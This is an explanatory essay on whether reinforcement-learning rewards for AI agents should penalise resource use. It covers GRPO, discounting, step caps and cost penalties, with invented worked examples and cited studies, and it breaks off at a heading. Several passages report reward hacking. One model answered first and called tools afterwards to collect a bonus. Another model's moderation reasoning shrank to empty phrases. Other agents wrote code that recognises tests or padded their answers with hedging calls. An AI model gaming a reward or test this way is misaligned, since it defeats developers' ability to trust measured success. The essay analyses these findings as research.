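# Should efficiency be an explicit term in an AI agent's reward, or be left implicit in rewards for task success?

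## The choice, and what a stranger needs to follow it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by writing text, calling a tool such as a web search or a command line, and reading the result. It repeats these steps until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit. Developers improve agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a rule called the reward function gives each attempt a numerical score, and training changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers have to write the reward function and decide what it includes.

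The simplest reward function gives an agent 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing. An efficiency term is any part of a reward that depends on the resources the attempt used, such as tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), steps, tool calls, time or money. Developers who leave it out are betting that the agent will learn to use resources efficiently as it learns to succeed, or that efficiency matters little compared with success. Developers who include it must decide how much success they would trade for efficiency, which is hard to determine.

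### Why the bill began to matter

This choice mattered little when language models mostly answered questions in a chat window. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3*, an analysis of how AI companies charge for their models, explains that flat monthly subscriptions used to work because people type slowly, take breaks and go home. But an agent can read files, run code and retry for hours.

GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, announced that from June 1, 2026, its coding assistant Copilot would charge by the tokens a customer consumes instead of by the number of requests. Under the old scheme, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub absorbed much of the difference. Now when an agent takes unnecessary steps, the customer pays for the extra tokens and can see the cost.

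Token price is a poor guide to that bill. The Decoder lists GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 87 cents, but a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more if it needs many tries. The number of tokens used per task is what counts, and an efficiency term in training would act on it.

There does seem to be room to make agents more efficient. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with tests attached. An agent fixing a bug used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Token use varied by up to 30 times between runs on the same problem, and on average the most expensive of an agent's four runs cost about twice as much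 as the cheapest.

Accuracy rose modestly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the next, then levelled off. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly far more often. This is only a correlation. An agent that has taken a wrong approach rereads files because it is stuck, and forbidding the rereading would not help it find the bug. But Bai and colleagues also compared the 230 problems that every model solved with the 100 that every model failed. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed, with GPT-5 using under half a million extra and Kimi-K2 about two million. Some agents seem to be better than others at knowing when to stop.

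### From one attempt to a changed model

*Agentic RL*, a practical overview by Wolfe, describes training as two alternating steps: the current model makes a batch of attempts, then an algorithm uses their rewards to change the model. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes how a project at the company Nebius AI used this process to teach an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to repair software.

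Each task is a bug report from a public project, together with an isolated copy of the code. The agent can run shell commands, search and open files, edit lines, and submit, which ends the attempt. One complete attempt, from reading the report to submitting, is a rollout, and the agent makes ten of them per task. The grader is a suite of tests, and a rollout earns 1 if its final patch passes and 0 otherwise. A rollout of several dozen steps therefore gets only one reward, at the end. The update then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better rollouts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. The loop then repeats with new tasks and the updated model.

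The model improved from 11% to 20% on SWE-bench Verified after a round of ordinary fine-tuning on its own successful attempts, and then to 39% after reinforcement learning.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the reward for passing all tests as a standard recipe for software agents. They object that a patch that passes nine tests out of ten earns the same 0 as a patch that passes none, and they would rather give partial credit, weighted towards the tests that few patches pass. This changes how the reward measures success, but a reward with partial credit is still a success-only reward as long as it doesn't depend on the resources the agent used.

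Efficiency matters for agents because they work in steps, and each further step can use more time and compute. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats an agent as making a sequence of decisions, in contrast to the older setting where a model gives one answer and stops. Reinforcement learning traditionally uses discounting, which shrinks a reward the later it comes. Golubev and colleagues simply add up the rewards of a rollout, so a late success is not discounted.

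### Scoring rollouts against each other

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy task nearly every rollout earns it, and on a hard one it is a rare event worth learning from. Group-relative training deals with this by comparing each rollout with the other rollouts of the same task:

> advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

The advantage sets the direction and size of the update. Suppose ten rollouts try to fix the same bug and seven succeed. The mean reward is 0.7, so each success has an advantage of +0.3 and each failure −0.7, and training makes the seven more likely and the three less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the rollout succeeded, the command that found the bug and the five pointless commands before it all become more likely.

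If all ten rollouts succeed or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to training. Golubev and colleagues discard such samples. Only differences in reward within the group affect training, so adding a constant to all ten rewards would change nothing.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method for mathematics problems and called it Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The original version also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.46, so +0.3 becomes +0.65 and −0.7 becomes −1.53.

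Some researchers drop the division by the standard deviation because it changes how much each task weighs. If a task has one success in ten attempts, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the division raises the success from +0.9 to +3. With five successes in ten, the standard deviation is 0.5, and each success goes from +0.5 to +1. The division therefore multiplies the updates by more than three for the first task but only by two for the second. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, which favours tasks that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and drops the division. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make the updates unstable.

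Wolfe reports that GRPO is the most common algorithm for training agents, but that some developers have moved away from it for long tasks. The developers of the model GLM-5.2 returned to an older algorithm, PPO, in which a second network (the critic) estimates how well a rollout is going. They switched because the software around the agent summarises the history of a very long rollout and splits the rollout into pieces, so rollouts of the same task produce different numbers of pieces, of very different lengths. The choice of what to reward is the same under either algorithm.

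### What an agent spends

The cost of an attempt is its measured use of one of several resources. For a plain language model, the number of tokens accounts for nearly all of it. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates that model's cost as the number of tokens times a cost per token. For an agent, it adds the costs of calling tools, consulting memory and repeating attempts.

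An agent can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. One call may run a large test suite for ten minutes and return a single line, while another returns a 3,000-line file almost instantly. Running two searches in parallel takes less time than running them one after the other, but uses as many tokens. The cost in money also depends on the provider's prices, which can change. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists risk separately, since deleting a database takes very few tokens. An efficiency term therefore has to name its unit, because it won't penalize what it doesn't count, such as tokens if it counts only calls, or waiting time if it counts only tokens.

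The model has no running memory of the task apart from its context, the text it receives as input each round. In Bai and colleagues' set-up, that input includes every earlier command and everything it returned, unchanged, so the tokens from an early call are counted again in every later round.

The amount of input a model reads grows faster than the number of tool calls, because the model rereads earlier outputs on every turn. Suppose each call returns 1,000 tokens, and the agent makes one call per turn, then takes one last turn to finish. In a run of 40 calls, the model reads the first output 40 times, the second 39 times, and so on down to the last, which it reads once. That comes to 820,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 for a run of five calls. Eight times as many calls lead to about 55 times as much input.

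Providers reduce this cost through caching. They store the results of processing old context and charge much less for rereading it. When Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached context was still the largest expense in every phase of the work, even though output costs far more per token. Liu and Li cite a similar figure from TraceLab, a study of agent workloads, in which cached context made up about 59.5% of the estimated cost. A useless file opened on the second turn is reread on every later turn, so it costs more than the same file opened on the last turn, even though the number of calls is the same.

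### The options, and an invented bug

Yang and colleagues count an agent as more efficient if it achieves the same success with fewer resources, or more success with the same resources. Few people would object to either test, but neither covers an agent that uses far fewer resources and fails slightly more often. A reward function has to cover that case, because it scores every attempt, and those scores determine whether training produces the more frugal agent or the more reliable one.

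The question is whether the reward should depend only on success, or also on the resources the agent uses. If it depends on both, the designer can use an additive penalty, which reduces the reward for success in proportion to the resources used, or a gated reward, which counts efficiency only if the task succeeded. A third option is a budget, which leaves the reward unchanged and states a limit on what one attempt may use. Some recipes combine success-only and efficiency-based rewards. Golubev and colleagues use only the 0-or-1 test result until a rollout passes a threshold number of steps, then subtract an amount that grows with every further step.

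An example with invented numbers makes the options easier to compare. An agent has to fix a bug and has four strategies. It can quit at once, submit a quick patch, write a patch and run the tests and correct what they turn up before submitting, or search the code exhaustively, trying everything it can think of before it submits. The bug also has a hard variant, on which every strategy has one tenth of its usual success rate.

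| Strategy | Tool calls | Success rate | Success rate, hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Quick patch | 5 | 70% | 7% |
| Patch and test | 12 | 90% | 9% |
| Exhaustive search | 40 | 92% | 9.2% |

With a success-only reward, a strategy's average reward is its success rate, which is 0.92 for exhaustive search and 0.90 for patch-and-test. Tool calls don't affect the reward, so exhaustive search wins by 2 points. If training runs long enough for so small a gap to have an effect, it will push the agent towards 40 calls per bug. On the hard variant, exhaustive search still leads, but by 0.2 points.

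Over a hundred ordinary bugs, patch-and-test makes 1,200 calls and fixes 90 bugs on average, while exhaustive search makes 4,000 calls and fixes 92. Each of the two extra fixes therefore takes 1,400 more calls, or 14,000 on the hard variant. Whether a fix is worth that many calls depends on the bug. Making 1,400 calls would be reasonable to fix a security hole in a bank's payment system but absurd to fix a typo on a help page, yet a success-only reward gives 1 for either fix.

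## What a reward for success alone teaches about efficiency

Many designers deliberately leave efficiency out of the reward. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise using the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. In their chess example, a program rewarded for capturing pieces as well as for winning may learn to capture pieces but lose the game. Likewise, a coding agent rewarded for making few tool calls may make few calls without fixing the bug.

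This advice doesn't obviously rule out an efficiency term, though. A reward for searching the code before opening files would prescribe a method. But a customer who pays by the token wants a cheap fix as well as a working one, so low cost is arguably part of what the agent should achieve. The advice counts much more strongly against rewarding habits that merely tend to go with good work than against penalizing the use of something that somebody has to pay for.

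A more practical worry is that every extra reward term gives the agent another way to score well without doing the job. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, which it could zoom in on, rotate, flip or draw on. One version gave a bonus to any rollout that both called a tool and ended in a correct answer. The model often wrote its answer first and used the tools afterwards, earning the bonus even though the tools contributed nothing. The bonus used tool calls as a proxy for careful looking, but training increased the calls without making the model look more carefully. An efficiency term would discourage calls rather than encourage them, but it carries the same risk.

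With a success-only reward, the designer also doesn't have to decide how many calls a fix is worth, or revise that decision when a provider changes its rates. Agents can still exploit such a reward, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the outputs that pass them, but the designer only has to protect the grader from being exploited.

### Pressure towards speed from outside the grader

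Even when the grader checks nothing but success, other settings of the training run can favour quick rollouts. Discounting is the clearest case. Suppose the designer multiplies the reward for a fix by a factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, once for every tool call the agent made. A fix after n calls then earns γⁿ instead of 1. Applied to the invented bug, this gives each strategy the following average reward:

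| Discount per call | Quick patch (5 calls) | Patch and test (12 calls) | Exhaustive search (40 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.920 |
| 0.999 | 0.697 | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| 0.99 | 0.666 | 0.798 | 0.615 |
| 0.95 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.118 |

Exhaustive search scores highest when there is no discount. Patch-and-test scores highest at discount factors of 0.999 and 0.99, and the quick patch does at 0.95, although it fixes 20 fewer bugs in every hundred. The best strategy changes at about 0.9992 and again at about 0.965, so a designer who picks a value between 0.9 and 1 out of habit could land on either side of these thresholds without noticing.

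So a discount is also a penalty on calls, only a less visible one. At 0.99, each further call reduces a successful rollout's remaining reward by 1%. The sixth call takes away 0.0095 and the fortieth 0.0068, so the penalty per call shrinks slightly as the rollout goes on. A failed rollout earns nothing at any length, because γⁿ times zero is zero, so quitting never earns more than continuing, however steep the discount. On the hard variant of the bug, every figure in the table shrinks to a tenth and the ranking stays the same.

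Group-relative training usually has no discount, but Moonshot AI used one to train Kimi-Researcher, a search agent it described in 2025. In a correct rollout of T steps, step i receives the final reward times γ^(T−i). The last step gets full credit regardless of the rollout's length, and earlier steps get progressively less. If γ were 0.99, the first step would receive 0.90 of the final reward in a 12-step success and 0.68 in a 40-step success, so training would favour first steps that lead to a correct answer sooner.

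Step caps are more common than discounts. Dong and colleagues allow ten turns of tool use per rollout. If an unfinished rollout counts as a failure, calls up to the cap don't reduce the reward, but an agent that needs more calls gets no reward. With a cap of 20 calls, exhaustive search runs out of calls before it can submit a patch, so patch-and-test wins. With a cap of 10, only the quick patch fits. But under a cap of 20, an agent that succeeds earns the same reward with 19 calls as with 12, so the cap rules out the longest rollouts without discouraging waste in shorter ones.

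The model's context limit effectively caps the length of a rollout in tokens. An agent that prints whole files reaches the limit after fewer tool calls than one that prints only the ten relevant lines, so the limit favours short tool outputs as well as few calls. Developers also cut off long rollouts because the rest of a batch may have to wait for the slowest one.

All of this depends on how the developer treats rollouts that are cut off at the length limit. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, reports more stable training after leaving these rollouts out of the update. The agent is then not penalized for reaching the limit, so the pressure to finish quickly disappears.

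The same recipe contains a softer version of the limit, which Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, used for agents that solve problems with a code interpreter. They add a length score to the reward:

> length score = 0, if the output is at least a set margin below the limit
>
> length score = (limit − margin − length) ÷ margin, inside the margin
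>
> length score = −1, beyond the limit

With a limit of 20,000 tokens and a margin of 4,000, an output of 16,000 tokens loses nothing, one of 18,000 loses half a point, and one of 20,000 loses a full point. This penalty is an efficiency term because it depends on the number of tokens used, even though its purpose is to keep rollouts from hitting the limit. It does not affect an agent whose outputs stay below 16,000 tokens.

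With this length penalty, Yu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters that scored 70.9% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 54.7% for their baseline. But they also loosened the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability at the same time, so the length penalty may account for little of the improvement.

### A reward at the goal or a charge for every step

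The choice between rewarding success and penalizing effort arose earlier in classical reinforcement learning. If an agent is looking for the exit of a maze, the designer can give it a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing before then, or a penalty of 1 for every step until it gets out. Without discounting, every route to the exit earns the same exit reward, whereas the step penalty makes the shortest route best. With discounting, the exit reward also favors shorter routes.

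A fixed penalty per step and a discount can still favour different routes when a route's length is uncertain. Suppose one route always takes ten steps, and another takes either one step or 21 with equal probability. The second averages 11 steps, so the fixed penalty favours the first. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the certain route is worth 0.35 and the gamble 0.50. Each extra step reduces the reward by less when the route is already long, so discounting favours a gamble that might end early. An agent trained with a steep discount may therefore learn to favour quick guesses.

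Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons showed in 1996 that the choice of reward also affects how long a learner takes to find the goal for the first time. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, a simple learner with no prior knowledge gets no information until it stumbles on the goal. In some mazes, the number of steps this takes grows exponentially with the number of positions. With a penalty for each step, the learner comes to rate the positions it has visited below those it hasn't, so it explores, and the number of steps needed grows far more slowly.

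*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a penalty for each time step on robots. The robot's only reward was −1 for every time step until it reached its goal. This led to better behaviour than denser rewards that guide the robot along the way, and the behaviour could score higher even when measured by the dense reward. How often the untrained robot reached the goal was a good early sign of whether it would learn. These results are good evidence for Sutton and Barto's advice.

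The robot example doesn't carry over directly to software agents. The robot's task ends when it reaches the goal, but a software agent can stop at any time. If the agent loses 1 point per call and gets nothing for success, its best strategy is to quit at once, for a total of zero. The reward for an agent that can quit must therefore include something for success, whatever else it contains. A language model also starts out with considerable ability to fix bugs, so it has less need for a penalty that drives exploration.

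### GRPO's preference for long failures

The training algorithm can have its own preference about length. The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout, which divides the advantage each token receives by the rollout's length:

> weight of one token = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the rollout

In the earlier group of ten rollouts with seven successes, each failure has an advantage of −0.7. Dividing this by length gives each token a weight of −0.0007 in a 1,000-token failure and −0.00007 in a 10,000-token failure, so training discourages each token of the longer failure only a tenth as strongly. Among the successes, training favors shorter rollouts because it encourages each of their tokens more strongly.

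*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects to GRPO's division by length as well as its division by the standard deviation. It argues that dividing by length makes the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong answers, so wrong answers grow longer over training. Without this division, all tokens in the group with the same advantage get the same weight, and wrong answers stop growing in this way.

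The bias makes it harder to tell what a model has learned from a reward for success alone. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero in 2025 with a reward for correct and correctly formatted answers, the answers grew steadily longer. Longer reasoning probably helped on hard mathematics. But under an algorithm that penalizes long failures less than short ones, some of the growth would have come from the algorithm rather than the reward, and would not have helped the model succeed.

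### When success-only training adds calls and when it removes them

Even without discounts, limits or a length bias, a success-only reward can change how many calls an agent makes, if its successes and failures differ in length. As a first approximation:

> change in average calls is proportional to p × (1 − p) × (average calls in successes − average calls in failures)

Here p is the success rate on the task. The agent drifts towards more calls if its successes took more calls than its failures, and towards fewer if they took fewer. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the agent solves the task half the time, and falls to zero when it always or never solves it.

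In the bug example, suppose the agent starts out choosing each of the four strategies equally often. Its successes average 20 calls and its failures 4, since most failures come from quitting. Training therefore pushes the number of calls up. Later, when the agent uses only patch-and-test and exhaustive search, equally often, its successes average 26.2 calls and its failures 24.4, and it succeeds 91% of the time. The upward pressure is now about 27 times weaker. The agent could keep making between 12 and 40 calls for a long time, because its reward hardly depends on the number.

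A success-only reward therefore discourages waste mainly when it accompanies failure rather than success. How much of each kind a real agent produces has to be measured.

### Agents that do too much

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 rollouts of two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web searches, file reading and calculation. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged each rollout call by call and marked every call the agent could have dropped or merged with a neighbouring one without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

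The judge found at least one removable call in 82.8% of the rollouts, and it marked 68.0% of all calls as removable. The larger model did only slightly better, with removable calls in 80.2% of its rollouts compared with 85.7% for the smaller model.

On one question about a clinical trial, for example, the 27B model found the trial with its first search and fetched the page with its second call. Seven of its next nine calls repeated searches for the trial's identifier, and then it ran Python three times to find the right field name in a response it already had. It answered correctly after 15 calls, and training with a success-only reward would encourage all of them.

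In another case, the 9B model used all 20 allowed calls and never answered. Only five advanced the task. Six of its searches returned a link to a World Bank table with the figures it needed, but it never opened the table. Training would discourage all 20 calls, including the five that helped.

Ye and colleagues sort the waste into three kinds, which differ in how often they accompany a wrong answer. Calls that brought no new information appeared in 90.7% of the wasteful rollouts, and 42.2% of the rollouts with such calls ended in a wrong answer. Repeats of earlier calls appeared in 63.4% of the wasteful rollouts, with an error rate of 68.1%. Unused clues, like the World Bank link, appeared in 41.5%, with an error rate of 73.7%. So the most common kind of waste is also the kind that most often accompanies a correct answer, and a reward for success alone does least to discourage waste when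 the answer is correct.

The association between repeated searches and wrong answers may partly reflect difficulty, since hard questions lead to more of both. Group-relative training, however, uses only the differences between rollouts of the same question.

Ye and colleagues checked the judge's decisions on a larger set of 7,964 calls against a mechanical rule that flags near-duplicates, meaning calls to the same tool with almost the same arguments and almost the same result. The judge marked 99.8% of the flagged calls as removable. But the rule flagged only 1,307 calls, about a sixth of the total, and these are the easy cases. It is harder to decide whether a search brought nothing new, and there is no independent check of the judge's decisions on that.

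The judge also had hindsight, because for that larger set it was given the whole rollout and the correct answer. A search that finds nothing is easy to remove afterwards, but the agent couldn't know the result before running it. The 68% is therefore better read as an upper limit on what a perfectly informed agent could save than as a measure of carelessness.

These figures also don't show that success-only rewards cause waste, because both models came straight from Qwen's general training and neither was trained on a success-only reward as a controlled test. Ye and colleagues argue that rewarding only correct answers makes extra exploration rational, which is true as long as exploring does no harm. They also cite work finding that models tend to call tools too often even before any training as agents.

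Data from Ye and colleagues suggest that training on success alone would remove some of the wasted calls. Their 9B model used up its limit of 20 calls in 15.6% of its rollouts, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer. When failed rollouts use the most calls, rewarding success should reduce calls even without an efficiency term. Ye and colleagues trained the model with an efficiency factor in the reward, and in the setting that used fewer calls, 58.5% of the calls saved came from rollouts that had hit the limit. A reward for success alone might have saved some of those calls, but they did not train a model with one for comparison.

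### Agents that do too little

Rewarding only success can also remove effort that a developer would have wanted to keep. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether a post breaks a policy. The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When the reward depended only on whether the verdict was right, the reasoning shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, until it was a few nearly empty phrases followed by "true" or "false".

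Liu and colleagues count this as reward hacking. It also cut costs by about 80%, though nobody had asked for that. Whether the saving is good depends on what the reasoning was for. They wanted explanations grounded in the policy, but the reward didn't include that. Measured factual errors fell during training, mainly because the model made fewer statements that could be wrong. Accuracy also soon stopped improving.

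It is less clear why the reasoning got shorter instead of staying the same length. Judging a post may not require much reasoning, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to move away from a correct answer. GRPO's extra push for short successes would also shorten reasoning, though Liu and colleagues normalise over whole sequences to reduce such length effects. The model had no tools, so the result is better evidence about reasoning tokens than about agents.

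Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two models that read images, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, with a tool that crops and enlarges part of a picture. They rewarded only task success, with no bonus or penalty for using the tool. Only Qwen3-VL had earlier training with cropping.

They saved a copy of each model every 80 updates, over 1,600 updates, and tested every copy twice on six benchmarks, once with the tool and once without. The difference between the two scores is what the tool contributes, and they split it up:

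> accuracy with tool − accuracy without tool = failures that the tool rescued − successes that the tool spoiled

Both parts on the right include cases where the model had a description of the tool but didn't call it, because the description alone can distract a model.

Most of the improvement had little to do with the tool. Changes in accuracy without it made up 70% of the total movement for Qwen2.5-VL and 78% for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues also trained both models without the tool, and their tool-free accuracy was almost the same as that of the models trained with it (64.4% compared with 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% compared with 68.1% for Qwen3-VL).

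Training changed what the cropping tool contributed, mainly by reducing harm. Cropping spoiled fewer answers that the models could already get right without it. The number of failures it rescued levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL and declined in Qwen3-VL, partly because the models got better at reading images without the tool and so had fewer failures to rescue. Here a success-only reward discourages unnecessary calls that risk spoiling a right answer, because they lower the agent's success rate. But the reward ignores the money and time a call takes, so it doesn't penalize a call that is useless but harmless.

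This caution also has a downside. Ma and colleagues looked at questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and also got wrong with the tool available. In 271 of 370 such cases, the model had not called the tool. They read 100 of these and judged that it should have done so in 82. But calling the tool more often would not reliably have fixed the failures. In the other 99 cases, the model did crop the image, but it cropped the wrong region 52 times and answered wrongly with the right region in view 37 times.

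Adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL call it more often. The tool then corrected more answers that would have been wrong without it, but also caused more errors on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The bonus had much less effect on Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool.

### What decides the direction

The habits a model brings into training matter a great deal. Dong and colleagues offer the best evidence, because they trained two models on the same success reward from different starting points. One started from Qwen2.5-VL as released. The other first went through a stage that rewarded it for using tools correctly, by zooming in on the right region, turning the page upright or drawing a line in the right place. After that stage, it received the same reward as the first model, based on the answer and its format.

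The first model stayed at about one tool call per question. Dong and colleagues describe this as almost never using tools, which overstates it, but one call isn't enough for a page that is both upside down and in small print. The second model made about three to five calls per question and kept doing so, although it no longer earned anything for them. The difference in accuracy depended heavily on the task:

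| Benchmark | Before training | Success reward only | Tool lessons, then success reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or flipped documents | 50.2 | 62.6 | 77.3 |
| Infographics at low resolution | 50.9 | 60.2 | 71.0 |
| Visual search in detailed images | 28.4 | 41.9 | 46.5 |
| Questions about tables | 66.2 | 70.6 | 70.2 |

The extra calls came with a gain of nearly 15 points on rotated documents and no gain on tables. The model with tool lessons also had an additional stage of training and more information about the images, so some of its lead may not come from making more calls. But if four calls work so much better than one on a rotated page, a reward for success should favour four, and the first model never learned to make that many. This is probably because it rarely tried to, and training can make a useful sequence of calls more likely only if the sequence already appears in a rollout.

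A model's existing habits can outweigh even a bonus for calling tools. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model built to reason at length before answering, on problems where it could run code. Their reward included a bonus of 0.1 for each tool call, so this was not a success-only run. The model rarely used the tool at first, and its calls fell to zero during training. It was already good at solving such problems without the tool, and the bonus could not reinforce calls it never made. The penalty near the length limit may have contributed, since code and its output take up room. After fine-tuning on examples of tool use, the same kind of model did call its tools during reinforcement learning.

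Extra effort also has to help on the tasks in the training set. Yu and colleagues found that their strongest models reasoned longer before each call and made fewer calls, over 70% of which ran successfully, while weaker models called often and with less success. The models differed in more than their calling habits, so this doesn't prove that fewer calls made them stronger. But it fits the idea that training for success can produce economical agents on problems where a careless call usually fails, even if the reward adds a small bonus for every call.

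Before training, a developer can make a rough forecast of how a success-only reward will change the number of calls by running the starting model several times on each task and comparing its successes with its failures. If the failures use more calls, as with the GAIA rollouts that hit the cap, the reward will probably reduce calls by itself for a while. If the successes use more, calls will increase, and the developer has to decide whether the extra successes are worth it. If there is no difference, the waste will mostly remain. However, the forecast covers only what the model already tries. On the rotated documents, a developer could easily have missed that four calls work better than one, because the untrained model would have produced so few rollouts with four good calls.

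## Subtracting a cost from the reward

When training on success alone leaves an agent wasteful, the designer can measure the resources each attempt used and subtract them from the reward. The main argument for this is that a reward should reflect what the designer wants. If the designer prefers a fix after 12 calls to the same fix after 40, a reward of 1 for each doesn't reflect that preference.

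Leaving cost out of the reward also determines how many calls a fix is worth, because it sets the cost of each call to zero. Any increase in the success rate, however small, then justifies any number of calls. Few developers would choose zero if they had to specify a value.

An explicit penalty in the reward function is also easy to inspect. A colleague can see that the reward for a fix equals the penalty for 50 calls, disagree, and change the number before the next training run. Discounts, step caps and context limits favour short rollouts too, but less visibly.

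Sometimes an efficiency term makes up for a flaw in the rest of the reward. In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025) trained three small models to write the tool calls a request needs. Their reward gave partial credit for each correct tool name and argument. Without a strict penalty, the models added extra calls as a hedge, because redundant calls still earned some credit. A model that can't identify which of two similar tools a request needs can call both and get credit for the right one.

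Their final reward scales this credit down in proportion to the excess, so a model that makes four calls when two would be enough gets half of it. They give no figures for the hedging, so it isn't clear how much the penalty helped. A reward for passing tests wouldn't give credit for redundant calls in the first place.

### What each price selects

The simplest way to charge for cost is an additive penalty:

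> R = s − λc

Here s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, c is the cost of the attempt, and λ (lambda) is the price, the reward lost per unit of cost. In the bug-fixing example, c is the number of tool calls, so a strategy's average reward is its success rate minus λ times its calls:

| Price per call | Quit | Quick patch (5 calls) | Patch and test (12 calls) | Exhaustive search (40 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
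| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.698 | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.120 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.300 | −1.080 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.300 | −1.500 | −7.080 |

Exhaustive search makes 28 more calls than patch-and-test, and its success rate is 0.02 higher. It therefore earns a higher reward only if λ, the penalty per call, is below 0.02 ÷ 28, or about 0.0007. Patch-and-test makes seven more calls than the quick patch and has a success rate 0.20 higher, so it is the best strategy when λ is between about 0.0007 and 0.029. The quick patch is best from there up to 0.14, where the penalty for its five calls equals its success rate of 0.70. Above 0.14, the agent does best by quitting at once.

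λ is easier to interpret as its inverse, 1 ÷ λ, which is the number of calls a fix is worth. At λ = 0.02, a fix is worth 50 calls. At the threshold of 0.0007, it is worth about 1,400, which is how many more calls exhaustive search needs for each extra fix. A developer can also calculate λ by dividing the average cost of a call by the dollar value of a fix. If a call costs 2 cents and a fix is worth $1, λ is 0.02. If the fix is worth $30, λ is 0.00067, which is below the threshold, so exhaustive search is the best strategy.

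For this bug, the developer probably needs only a rough guess at the value of a fix, because patch-and-test is best over a 40-fold range of prices.

### Why an agent learns to quit hard tasks

The same penalty can have a very different effect on the hard variant, where every success rate is a tenth as high. At λ = 0.02, the average reward is 0.07 − 0.10 = −0.03 for the quick patch, −0.15 for patch-and-test and −0.71 for exhaustive search. Quitting earns 0, so it is now the best strategy.

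This happens even though every success still scores higher than every failure. The longest success takes 40 calls and earns 0.20, while no failure earns more than 0. But the agent can only choose a strategy that succeeds with some probability. On the hard variant, a quick patch earns 0.90 in 7% of attempts and −0.10 in the other 93%. An attempt has a higher expected reward than quitting only if its chance of success is greater than λc, which at this value of λ is 10% for five calls, 24% for 12 and 80% for 40.

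A natural way to set the weight of a reward term is to check that it keeps outcomes in the right order. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents that earn a bonus for retrieving useful evidence, setting the bonus's weight at 0.25 so that a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. The check works better for a bonus than for a subtracted cost, because a bonus can't push an attempt's reward below zero. With a subtracted cost, a designer also has to consider how often the agent succeeds.

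*Beyond Outcome Rewards* also tests the weight of its bonus before training, and designers could test the weight of a cost the same way. It applied several weights to 3,840 saved rollouts and measured how often the bonus reversed the order of two rollouts or flipped the sign of an advantage. A cost can flip the sign even if every success still scores higher than every failure. Suppose eight of ten rollouts fix the ordinary bug in five calls, one fixes it in 40, and one fails after 12. At λ = 0.02, the mean reward is 0.716, so the 40-call success has an advantage of −0.516, and training makes it less likely. With a success-only reward, its advantage would be +0.1.

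Quitting the hard variant may be the right decision. The quick patch needs about 71 calls per fix there, which is too many if a fix is worth only 50. But a designer who chose 0.02 to reduce waste on bugs the agent already fixes did not mean to set a value on fixing hard ones. Hard bugs may be worth more, yet the formula gives 1 for any fix. An agent that quits also stops producing the rare successes it could learn from, which is one way training can collapse.

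A lower penalty would help in this case, since any value between about 0.0007 and 0.0029 makes patch-and-test the best strategy on both variants. But the tasks in a training set can differ in difficulty by much more than a factor of ten. If a bug's success rates were a hundredth of the ordinary bug's, patch-and-test would be best only at penalties between 0.000007 and 0.00029, and no single penalty would suit both bugs.

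### Effort costs in simulated control

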